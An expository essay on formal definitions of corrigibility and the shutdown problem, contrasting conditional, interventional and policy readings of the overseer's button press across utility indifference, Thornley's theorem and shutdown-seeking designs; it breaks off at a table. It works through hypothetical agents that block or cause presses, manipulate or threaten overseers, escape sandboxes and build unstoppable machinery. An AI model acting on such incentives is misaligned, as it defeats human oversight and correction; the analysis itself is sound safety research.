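# Counterfactuals in formal definitions of corrigibility: conditioning on, intervening on and quantifying over the overseer's actions

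## The shutdown button model and three readings of "if the overseer presses"

Corrigibility is an artificial agent's disposition to let the people in charge of it stop or correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to AI research and studied it in a small model with an agent, an overseer (the person or group entitled to stop the agent) and a shutdown button. Other researchers have since written competing formal definitions, which contain a clause about what the agent does, or can expect to gain, if the overseer presses the button. This "if" has at least three mathematical readings, and an agent can satisfy a definition on one reading and fail it on another.

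Ordinary English has the same ambiguity. Gallow (2021), in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, retells an exchange between two people on a roof with no safety net below. One warns the other that he would die if he were to jump. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net. Neither says anything false. The first speaker holds the missing net fixed and follows the consequences of the jump. The second holds his own good sense fixed and works back to what must have come before the jump. Similarly, if an overseer presses the button because a task has gone wrong, "if she had not pressed" could mean that the same failed task would have run on, or that the task must have been going well, since otherwise she would have pressed.

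### The model and its five requirements

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. It must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

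Agents do not behave this way by default. An agent with almost any goal will usually achieve more of it by staying switched on with that goal intact, so an agent with a mistaken goal has reason to resist correction even when it knows that its makers intended something else. Soares and colleagues argue that penalizing deception does not remove this reason, because the penalty rewards the agent for finding ways to influence the programmers that do not count as deception under the penalty's definition. They therefore looked for a design that never creates an incentive to resist. They used shutdown as their test case because it is a crude form of correction and easy to model, and they did not expect anyone to fit a literal button to a real machine.

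The model has three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a1. Next, the overseer either presses the button or doesn't, and the agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether the button was pressed. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which can be to shut down. Let B = 1 if the button registers the overseer's shutdown request, and B = 0 if it does not. The agent might use a1 to undermine a later shutdown by disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking the overseer out of pressing it, or building a second agent that has no button.

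A utility function assigns a number to each complete course of events (a1, o, a2), with higher numbers for better ones. Since the agent cannot be sure what it will observe, it ranks its first actions by expected utility: multiply the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, and add up the results. The agent plans backwards. For every first action and observation it works out the best second action, A2(a1, o), and then it chooses the a1 that maximises

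Σ_o p(o ; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)).

Here p(o ; a1) is the probability of observing o once the agent has taken action a1. The semicolon indicates that the agent sets a1. Soares and colleagues put the button press after a vertical bar, which usually indicates something one learns.

The model has two utility functions. The task utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown utility, U_S, is the goal the agent should pursue after the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers can specify U_S, but admit this is unrealistic. For example, an agent halfway through constructing a building should perhaps not freeze its heavy machinery while people are nearby, but if it first dismantled everything it had begun, parts of it would have to stay active for hours or days.

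The problem is to combine U_N and U_S into one function, U, that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if the overseer presses the button.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring about a press.
4. U gives the agent an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
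5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no function that met all five criteria. Researchers still use the list as a yardstick. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way of making goals corrigible and checks it against the five criteria, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward signal can meet all of them across a class of problems in which the agent can tamper with its own reward. In a shorter version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, the agent should shut down after a press, try neither to cause nor to prevent one, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing a press because he sees nothing obviously wrong with an agent that encourages people to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

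Only the first of the five requirements contains the word "if", but "otherwise" in the last one means "if the overseer does not press". The two requirements about preventing and causing a press depend on how the utility the agent expects with a press compares with the utility it expects without one. If the designer sets these payoffs badly, the agent has a reason to block the button or to push it. Utility indifference, the family of designs that Soares and colleagues examined, is meant to make the two expected utilities equal. A designer who tries this must first calculate a quantity such as "task utility if no press comes".

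### One failing task, two answers

Suppose a task is worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails, and it fails with probability 0.2. The overseer sees the result and presses the button if and only if the task has failed. The press comes too late to change the task's value, so U_N depends only on whether the task worked, and its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. What is the expected task utility if the overseer does not press?

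One way to answer is by conditioning, which takes "if" to mean "among the cases in which". The conditional probability of an event A given an event C is the probability that both happen, divided by the probability of C:

P(A | C) = P(A and C) / P(C).

Conditioning on C discards every case where C is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Suppose that in 80 of 100 runs the task works and the overseer doesn't press the button, while in the other 20 it fails and the overseer presses. Conditioning on no press keeps only the 80 successful runs, each worth 10, so E[U_N | B = 0] = 10. The absence of a press is evidence that the task worked, but did not help it work.

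The other way is to intervene: to take "if" to mean that something sets the button to "unpressed" whatever the overseer wants. Probabilities alone do not settle what would happen then. One also needs a description of what depends on what, and the usual tool for that is a structural causal model. As Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, set it out, such a model has background variables, which carry all the randomness, and a function for each remaining variable, which gives its value from the values of its direct causes and its own background variable. The dependencies may not run in a circle. With F = 1 for failure, the failing task takes three lines:

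- F = 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise F = 0
- B = F
- U_N = 10 × (1 − F)

The middle line is the overseer's rule. Judea Pearl's do-operator replaces that line with a constant and leaves the other two unchanged. Under do(B = 0), the task fails as often as before because the button has no effect on F, so E[U_N | do(B = 0)] = 8. This expectation now covers all 100 runs, including the 20 in which the task has failed and the overseer is pressing a button that does nothing, as if its wire had been cut.

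Conditioning on a press and intervening to cause one also give different expected values of U_N. E[U_N | B = 1] is 0, because the overseer presses only when the task fails, while E[U_N | do(B = 1)] is 8, because a press does not harm a task that is already over.

*Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) illustrates the difference with a sprinkler whose use depends on the season. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but someone who turns it on by hand can infer neither.

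Both estimates are correct, 10 for a person who has just learned that no press came and 8 for a person about to disconnect the button. But the two quantities behave very differently when an agent maximises them. Suppose the agent could switch to a sloppier method that fails with probability 0.9. With the same watchful overseer, E[U_N | B = 0] stays at 10, because her presses still remove every failure from the cases where B = 0, while E[U_N | do(B = 0)] drops to 1.

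### Every rule the overseer might follow

Both calculations assumed an overseer who presses on failure and only on failure. The third reading drops this assumption. It uses the idea of a policy, a rule that maps what an agent or overseer observes to what it does. In the models of Everitt and colleagues, the agent's decision starts out with no function attached, and choosing a policy means supplying one. The overseer's line, B = F, is also a policy, and a modeller can replace it with a constant or with another rule. Everitt and colleagues call replacing it with another rule a soft intervention. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the same device in a general model of the shutdown problem. They represent the human's request as a variable H, with H = 0 for a request to shut down, which reverses the coding used here. On this reading, "if the overseer presses" means "however her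 presses depend on what she sees", and an agent satisfies the definition only if the required property holds under every such rule.

An overseer who sees only whether the task worked can follow four rules that leave nothing to chance:

| Overseer's rule | Expected task utility, conditioning on B = 0 | Expected task utility under do(B = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Press only if the task fails | 10 | 8 |
| Press only if the task works | 0 | 8 |
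| Never press | 8 | 8 |
| Always press | undefined (no unpressed cases) | 8 |

The conditional figure depends entirely on the rule, but the figure under intervention is the same for every rule because do(B = 0) in effect replaces the rule with "never press". The two columns therefore agree in the "never press" row.

With all four rules in play, the result is a property that either holds under every rule or fails, rather than a single number. Suppose that the agent, when choosing its second action, ignores the button and shuts down exactly when it sees that the task has failed. With the original overseer, it shuts down after every press, so P(shutdown | B = 1) = 1. Under do(B = 1), a press comes in all 100 runs, and the agent shuts down in 20. With an overseer who presses only when the task works, it never shuts down after a press. A second agent, which shuts down whenever a press comes, passes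 under all four rules (trivially if the overseer never presses). Records of the original overseer's presses would be no help in distinguishing the two agents, since both shut down after every press. The drawback of the stricter test is that it includes some odd overseers, and a definition of this kind must specify which of them count.

The term "policy counterfactual" in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) can cause confusion here because it refers to the agent's policy. In the paper's example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert and later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear them. To stop the robot from giving everyone a wristband, the paper makes the reward depend on whether the customer would have had one if the robot had always checked identity cards. This counterfactual fixes a default policy for the robot and does not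 range over overseers.

### Presses that carry information

The readings agree when the press is independent of everything else that matters. Let the overseer decide by rolling a die, without looking at the task. The unpressed runs then contain failures in the usual proportion, and E[U_N | B = 0] is 8, the same as under intervention and the same for every other rule that presses with a fixed probability below 1. More generally, if she presses with probability r after a failure and q after a success, then

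E[U_N | B = 0] = 10 × 0.8(1 − q) / [0.8(1 − q) + 0.2(1 − r)].

Conditioning on B = 0 gives 8 when r equals q. It gives about 8.9 for an overseer who catches half of the failures and never presses by mistake, and about 9.7 for one who catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly presses after 10 percent of successes. The figure under do(B = 0) is 8 in every case, so in these examples the gap between the readings widens as the overseer gets better at telling failures from successes. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) states that, in general, conditioning and intervening differ when two variables share an uncontrolled cause. Here the shared cause is F, which determines both the press and the worth of the task.

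Real overseers press the button for reasons, not at random. Thorstad's reply to Thornley centres on this point. He argues that a shutdown request is a credible signal that continuing may end very badly, so an agent that receives one should revise its beliefs about what will happen if it continues. Carey and Everitt build a similar link into their definition of a vigilant overseer, one who requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. The definition allows her to press at other times too, so an overseer who always presses counts as vigilant even though her presses give the agent no information. But an overseer who wants any use out of the agent has to press selectively, and her presses then carry information about how things are going.

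Assuming independence therefore ignores the purpose of the button. The do-operator imposes independence, which creates a problem of its own. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, observed that an agent which cares only about cases where something outside the overseer's control sets the button will act as though the press were unrelated to anyone's intention to press. In the failing-task model, such an agent gives full weight to the 20 runs in 100 in which the overseer wants to stop it and the button does not respond, although those runs never happen with a working button.

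## Fixed rewards for shutdown: why an agent blocks or presses its own button

The simplest way to combine the two utility functions doesn't require calculating what would happen without a press. The agent receives its task utility, U_N, unless the button is pressed, in which case it receives a fixed payoff, c, for shutting down and less for doing anything else. It therefore shuts down when the button is pressed. But Soares and colleagues proved that the wrong value of c gives the agent a reason to tamper with the button beforehand.

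Adding the same number to every outcome leaves a utility function's ranking unchanged, so the size of c makes no difference within U_S. An agent that cared only about U_S would behave identically with c = 2 and c = 2,000, as long as carrying on gave it less utility than shutting down. The size of c starts to matter when the agent can compare it with the utility it would get from the task.

### What the agent will pay to move the button

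Suppose the task is worth 10 and the chance of a press is 0.5, regardless of how the task is going. The agent can give up 1 unit of task utility to manipulate the overseer or the button, which changes the chance of a press to either 0.1 or 0.9. If the shutdown reward is c = 2, doing nothing yields 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, while blocking the button yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. The table gives the same calculation for other payoffs and task values.

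| Payoff c | Task value | Do nothing | Block a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | 4 | 7 | 3.7 | **9.3** |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | **18.1** | 10.9 |

Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues covers blocking. Let v be the value of the task without manipulation, χ the cost of manipulating, p the chance of no press if the agent does nothing, and δ the amount by which manipulation raises that chance. The agent prefers to block whenever c is below

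ζ = v − χ − pχ/δ.

In the example this is 10 − 1 − 0.5/0.4 = 7.75. Theorem 2 similarly gives an upper threshold, here 10.25, above which the agent prefers to cause a press. Between 7.75 and 10.25 it leaves the button alone.

This range is lopsided because manipulation lowers task utility, which counts only if the button isn't pressed. An agent that blocks the button will probably bear that loss, while one that causes a press will probably escape it, so damage to its own work is a weak deterrent against causing a press. With c = 20, the agent would gain even from a manipulation that wiped out the whole value of the task, since that would yield 0.9 × 20 = 18, against 15 for doing nothing.

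If an agent is rewarded for being shut down but cannot reach the button, it has to persuade the overseer to press it. The overseer has the button in order to stop an agent that misbehaves, so the agent might do harm on purpose to convince its programmers to shut it down, as Soares and colleagues point out.

The theorems concern actions that reduce task utility and change the chance of a press. This is not a definition of manipulation, because some of these actions are innocent. For example, an agent might take extra trouble to make sure that a machine it builds obeys shutdown commands, which might make the overseer less inclined to press the button. The theorems also don't cover every incentive to tamper. An agent with perfectly balanced payoffs can still have a reason to cause presses if its designer balanced the payoffs by conditioning.

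### Why a constant does not stay balanced

Soares and colleagues note that in this small model the designer can remove both incentives by setting c to the highest task utility available without a press, which is 10 in the example. A value near 10 also works if manipulation carries a large utility penalty. As the penalty shrinks, c has to be closer to 10. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range narrows to between 9.775 and 10.025.

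But the agent's prospects change as it works, while c stays fixed. If the task's value falls to 4, doing nothing yields 7 and causing a press yields 9.3. If it rises to 20, blocking the button is best. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to protect itself. With c = 10 and a manipulation cost of 1, the agent leaves the button alone only while the task is worth between 9.75 and 12.25, so a 3 percent drop from the task's original value is enough to make the agent seek a press.

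A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves, and modelled death as the environment sending no further observations. The probabilities of the possible next observations then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability of death. They proved that the agent acts exactly as if death led to a permanent state with a reward of zero. This zero works like a fixed c, although it follows from the model of death and nobody chose it.

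If all rewards are zero or more, and some action has a value above zero, this agent never takes an action that leads to certain death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore turns a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Subtracting a constant from every reward ordinarily does not affect behavior, but it does here because the reward for being dead stays at zero.

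A shutdown payoff stays balanced only if it changes with the agent's prospects, so the designer needs an up-to-date figure for "task utility if no press comes". In the example above, conditioning and intervening give the same figure, because the press is unrelated to how the task is going. A fixed payoff therefore fails under either reading of "if", but any attempt to fix this with a changing payoff depends on which reading is used.

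### Designs that reward shutdown on purpose

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) accept the agent's incentive to cause a press instead of trying to offset it. They propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. The designers put obstacles between the agent and the button, and remove them once it has done useful work. They might keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, so that an agent that learned to hack would use the skill to shut itself down.

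Goldstein and Robinson accept that such an agent may manipulate people. If asked for cute pictures of animals, it might produce disturbing ones until somebody turns it off. They treat this as a fault in the agent's surroundings that designers can correct on the next attempt, for example by responding to bad behavior with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent running with too little computing power to manipulate anyone. They concede that utility indifference avoids manipulation, but think its exact balance of payoffs would be much harder to train into a system than a plain reward for shutdown. Their answer is convincing for disturbing pictures, but less so for an agent whose first attempt to alarm people does lasting damage, because the designers learn of the fault only after the harm.

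*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) makes shutdown the agent's primary goal and the task a secondary goal, which the agent pursues when it cannot shut itself down. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, with the shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can escape it and reach the button. Conitzer lists several ways this could go wrong. The agent might shut itself down by blowing up the world, launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or delay shutdown while it rearranges the world to suit its plan.

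Conitzer also sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that a safer level of ability is always enough to escape the inner sandbox, that developers test an AI at roughly that level before building anything stronger, that this AI immediately presses the button, and that the developers then stop. He calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof mainly to show how hard it would be to devise a foolproof arrangement.

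### Thornley's theorem

Soares and colleagues assumed an agent that maximises expected utility. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a more general result about agents that merely have preferences between lotteries, which assign probabilities to possible courses of events. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. It estimates that the chance of a press is g if it leaves the button alone, a lower f if it tries to prevent a press, and a higher h if it tries to cause one. Its choice affects only these chances, so manipulating the button doesn't make what follows a press, or the absence of one, any worse.

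Write P for the lottery the agent expects after a press and U for the one it expects without a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which others are available.
- It predicts what it will do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options.
- It does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button, if everything else is the same.
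- It does not care about shifts of probability between lotteries to which it is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent that meets all six conditions will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers U to P, and to cause one if it prefers P to U. The proof first uses the agent's indifference to manipulation to show that the agent values U equally whichever action led to it, and likewise P. The three actions then differ only in how likely they make U and P. By the last condition, the agent picks the action that makes its preferred lottery most likely.

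Thornley adds that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often care whether its button is pressed. Suppose an agent can have a short run or a long one, and in either case it discovers between zero and five facts and prefers more to fewer. Suppose also that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two lotteries it prefers one or is indifferent. The agent can then be indifferent in at most six of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to tamper with the button.

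Another theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to manipulate the button. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that a day with no discoveries before shutdown adds no value. It will then give up discovering 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

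To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer must be sure that it violates at least one condition of these theorems. Thornley observes that the correcting term in utility indifference violates the first condition, and he is exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which have no preference between runs of different lengths. Thorstad objects that such agents lose a lot of performance, because they keep choosing at random between a short run and a long one even when they could achieve far more in the long one.

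### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad disputes what the proof shows about an agent that someone has asked to stop, though not the proof itself. He mainly objects to the condition that the agent does not care whether it tried to manipulate the button. He gives the example of a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog unconditionally prefers eating it to dropping it, but conditional on his owner telling him to drop it, he prefers to drop it, and he does. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes only unconditional preferences, since nobody in the model has yet asked the agent to shut down.

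He therefore adds an earlier step at which a human may make a request. The request gives the agent evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Without a request, an agent might also see trying to prevent a press and trying to cause one as differing only in their results. After a request, trying to prevent a press defies a human, so an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between the two.

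Thornley considers training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but he doubts that anyone could be confident that the training had worked. A developer can penalise an agent for blocking access to the button, but the agent could also mislead the overseer, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that ignore the real one. It might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to make it pass up an unusually attractive opportunity. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if agents were already inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop, which Thornley has not shown.

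Thorstad's reply covers only what an agent does after a shutdown request. An agent that would obey a request may still prefer not to receive one, and it can act on that preference beforehand by hiding its mistakes or disabling the button. Thorstad's own version of the problem forbids agents to prevent shutdown requests, but a preference that takes effect only after a request does not stop them from doing so.

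His point about evidence is stronger, as the failing task from the previous section shows. In that task the overseer presses the button only after a failure, so the agent receives 10 in 80 runs out of 100 and c in the other 20. Leaving the button alone yields 8 + 0.2c on average. Disconnecting it without penalty yields only 8, because the failed runs still earn 0. Causing a press in every run yields c. The agent therefore leaves the button alone for any c between 0 and 10, a far wider range than when presses come at random. Thornley's model excludes this case, because disconnecting the button changes the agent's expected reward when no press comes.

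However, the wide range depends on U_N counting the same failures as the overseer. Suppose instead that she presses the button in 20 runs because of damage that U_N does not count, so every run is worth 10 to the agent. Disconnecting the button then yields 10, which is better than leaving it alone if c is below 10, and causing a press is best if c is above 10. The agent has no reason to interfere only if c is exactly 10.

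## Utility indifference by conditioning, and managing the news

Utility indifference replaces the fixed shutdown payoff with one that the agent calculates. Soares and colleagues adapted the idea from earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, and calculated the payoff by conditioning on whether the shutdown button is pressed. The resulting agent won't spend resources to make presses more or less frequent, but it will spend them to have presses come at convenient times. It also won't spend resources to keep the machines it builds stoppable.

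### The correction term

The combined utility function has two cases:

- U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if B = 0
- U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if B = 1

Here f is a correction function, a term that cancels whatever the agent would gain or lose through a press. Soares and colleagues chose it so that, for each first action, the agent expects the same utility with a press as without one:

f(a1) = E[U_N | B = 0; a1] − E[U_S | B = 1; a1].

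The first term is a bonus equal to the task utility the agent would expect in the runs without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second term is a penalty equal to the utility the agent expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to seek a press either. In the failing task from the first section, the bonus is 10 rather than 8.

This definition avoids circularity because f depends only on the first action. Calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do at the second step, which depends on U, which contains f. But when the agent chooses a2 after a press, f(a1) is the same for every option, so it does not change which is best. A designer can therefore find the best second actions first, using U_S alone after a press and U_N alone otherwise, and then calculate the two expectations and subtract. Theorem 3 of the paper follows: after a press, the agent acts exactly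 like one that has only U_S, so it shuts down.

The formula conditions on both a press and the absence of one, so each must have nonzero probability whatever the agent does. Carey and Everitt state this assumption explicitly in their analysis of the design. An agent that acts over many steps also needs a separate correction for every partial history, which the three-step model avoids.

### Why the chance of a press drops out

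Let p be the chance of a press after the agent takes a1. If no press comes, the agent expects E[U_N | B = 0; a1]. If one comes, it expects

E[U_S | B = 1; a1] + f(a1) = E[U_N | B = 0; a1],

because the penalty in f cancels the shutdown utility and leaves only the bonus. The average over both cases is

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) · E[U_N | B = 0; a1] + p · E[U_N | B = 0; a1] = E[U_N | B = 0; a1].

So p has no effect on the total, and the agent picks the first action a1 that maximizes E[U_N | B = 0; a1] (Theorem 4).

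In the earlier example, the task is worth 10, the chance of a press is 0.5 and manipulation lowers utility by 1. If shutting down is worth 2, the correction is 8 for doing nothing and 7 for manipulating, so doing nothing yields 10 and either kind of manipulation yields 9. If shutting down is worth 20, the corrections become −10 and −11, and the totals are still 10 and 9. The agent still loses 1 by manipulating the button if the task's value falls to 4 or rises to 20. The design also works when the overseer presses because of damage that U_N does not count. U_N assigns 10 to every run, so the agent gets 10 after a press too, without anyone having to choose that number.

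Theorem 5 restates this result in terms of belief. Before it learns whether a press has come, the agent acts exactly like one that has only U_N and is certain that no press will come. Its real beliefs must still be accurate, because it needs them to calculate f. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this behavior effective disbelief. They compare the agent to someone who is sure a coin will land tails and would therefore bet against heads at any odds. An agent with the correction f would accept a bet that wins 1 if no press comes and loses 1,000 if one does, even when the chance of a press is 99 percent. The bet raises E[U_N | B = 0] by 1, and f increases to cover the loss.

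Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that giving an agent a constant payoff whenever an event happens can make it act as if it believes the event won't happen. Their proof covers only events whose probability the agent cannot influence. But an agent can influence whether its shutdown button is pressed, and therefore which runs count as "no press", which are the only runs that affect its score.

### The coin and the arm

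Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin toss. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can just watch the toss, or first build a tiny arm that presses the agent's shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent watches, half the unpressed runs are heads, and it scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, every tails run ends in a press. All the unpressed runs are then heads, and it scores 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10, so it builds the arm.

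The arm does not affect the coin. Suppose that shutting down is worth 0, so that f = 10 − 0 = 10. On heads, the agent gets 10 from the task. On tails, the arm presses the button, the agent shuts down, and the correction adds 10. The agent gets compensation instead of a loss, and the compensation equals the value of a win because the button now goes unpressed only in runs that the agent wins.

If building the arm reduces task utility by 1, building it scores 9 and watching scores 5. The agent would build the arm for any reduction below 5. Even an unreliable arm that presses after 90 percent of tails, and by mistake after 10 percent of heads, scores 9 if building it doesn't reduce task utility. Under do(B = 0), by contrast, every arm that doesn't reduce task utility scores 5, and the arm that reduces it by 1 scores 4.

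None of this contradicts Theorem 4, under which the agent will not pay to change the probability of a press as such. The three arms in this table all press the button half the time:

| Arrangement | Chance of a press | Expected task utility, conditioned on B = 0 | Expected task utility under do(B = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arm | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Arm that presses at random | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Arm that presses on tails | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
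| Arm that presses on heads | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent would give up no resources to install the random arm. It would give up some to install the arm that presses on tails, or to remove the arm that presses on heads if somebody else had installed it. It therefore has an incentive to cause some presses and prevent others, which violates two of the five requirements. Thorstad, who does not forbid agents to cause shutdown requests, could accept the first incentive but not the second.

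### When the overseer does the pressing

The coin toss is harmless, but the same reasoning can lead the agent to take very unlikely gambles. Suppose a safe project is worth 10, while a risky one is worth 1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, so that it is worth 1 on average. If the agent also arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the gamble fails, the risky project's expected value given no press is 1,000. The agent therefore chooses it, and in 999 runs out of 1,000 it shuts itself down without achieving anything. Soares and colleagues note that the outcome the agent bets on can be arbitrarily unlikely.

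Often the agent won't need an arm, because a watchful overseer has the same effect. In the failing task, the careful method and the sloppy one, which fails 90 percent of the time, both score 10. If the sloppy method saves effort, so that a success is worth 11 instead of 10, the agent switches to it. Under do(B = 0), the sloppy method scores 1.1 and the careful one 8. This may be the most worrying version of the problem, since it requires only a competent overseer and nothing unusual from the agent.

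If the overseer would not press after bad luck, the agent can give her a reason to. Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent without access to its own button might commit in advance to destructive acts whenever something goes badly. In the coin example, the agent could commit to wrecking a laboratory if the coin lands tails, which U_N counts as −100. If the overseer always responds with a press, the damage never occurs in an unpressed run and the plan scores 10. If she responds 99 percent of the time, it scores about 8.9, which is still better than the 5 from watching the coin. At 95 percent it scores about 4.8, and the agent would rather watch the coin. The threat therefore works better the more dependable the overseer is. The agent has to commit before the toss, because once it has seen tails, it has lost the toss whether or not she presses, and damage can only lower its score.

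If the overseer presses after good news, the agent has the opposite incentive, and the possibility that U_N is mistaken matters most here. Suppose that in half of all runs the agent finds a loophole worth 100 by U_N, which its overseer regards as a disaster, and that she presses whenever it does. The button is meant for such cases. The other runs are worth 10. If the agent leaves her alone, it scores 10, because her presses remove all the loophole runs from the average. If it gives up 1 unit in every run to persuade her not to press, it scores 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 9 = 54. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent would have an incentive to modify its programmers to remove their tendency to press in these cases.

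An agent may also manipulate people because its task rewards it for doing so. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the human is as likely to want a shutdown as not, and manipulation can stop her from requesting one she wants. The utility-indifferent agent manipulates her because this raises its task reward in the runs without a request, though it still obeys any request she makes. Her expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down. The correction function removes only the incentive that comes from the press itself, not incentives to manipulate that come from U_N.

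### Where the phrase comes from

Soares and colleagues describe the agent with the arm as managing the news. The phrase comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it in *Causal decision theory* (1981) to criticise evidential decision theory. Evidential decision theory conditions on the act, ranking it by how good one would expect things to be on learning that one had performed it. Lewis objected that this recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside one's control, and defended causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it brings about.

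The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* gives a version in which a game show hides either $1,000,000 or nothing behind one door and $10,000 behind another. A contestant may open the first door or both. The producers put the million there only if they predicted that she would open just the first, and their predictions are 51 percent reliable. Conditioning on her choice, she expects $510,000 from opening the first door and $500,000 from opening both, so according to evidential decision theory she should open only the first. But the producers have already either put the million there or not, and opening both doors gets her $10,000 more in either case.

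Philosophers disagree about whether this shows that evidential decision theory is irrational. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that Lewis was right but chose a poor example. The correct answer to Newcomb's problem remains controversial. Functional decision theory also leaves a prize behind, but without managing the news. Under this theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output, including wherever a predictor has run the same procedure.

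They propose a different case, in which captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner if it lands tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will choose the same way each time. If he does not pay, a red light means a 90 percent chance of torture. If he does, some lights will be red regardless of the coin, so seeing red is weaker evidence of tails. In a version with lights of varying brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to reason after memory loss, paying lowers the chance of torture given a red light to about 87 percent. Under evidential decision theory he should therefore pay, although the captors torture prisoners who pay just as often as those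 who don't.

Gallow also rejects the evidential answer to Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it is a mistake to ignore news altogether. When choosing, a person should disregard the news an act carries about what the world has already provided, but take into account the news it carries about how much good the act itself will do. He thinks evidential decision theory goes wrong by failing to separate these two kinds of news.

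The rigged light and the coin-pressing arm both change the mix of cases in which a signal appears (a red light, or an unpressed button) without making bad outcomes any rarer. But evidential decision theory conditions on the agent's own act, while utility indifference conditions on the overseer's press. An evidential agent that had only U_N would therefore not build the arm. Building it is no evidence about the coin, which is fair either way, so the arm would score 5 before subtracting its cost, the same as watching.

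Causal decision theory would not fix an agent that has the correction function either. Soares and colleagues' agent already treats its own acts as causes, and it still builds the arm, because the arm causes it to collect 10 after tails. Building the arm is sensible given that utility function. The mistake is in f, which the designer calculated by conditioning, and it remains whichever decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem. Soares and colleagues suggested that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it, and later designs replace the conditioning with an intervention on the button.

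### Machinery that nobody can stop

The design has a second failure, which doesn't depend on luck. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, writing the software that will control its heavy machinery. The agent could write the software so that the machinery halts safely when someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose the project is worth 50, writing the software this way reduces task utility by 1, and machinery that keeps running after a press reduces shutdown utility by 100.

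| | Obedient software | Disobedient software |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility without a press | 49 | 50 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −100 |
| Correction | 49 | 150 |
| Total after a press | 49 | 50 |

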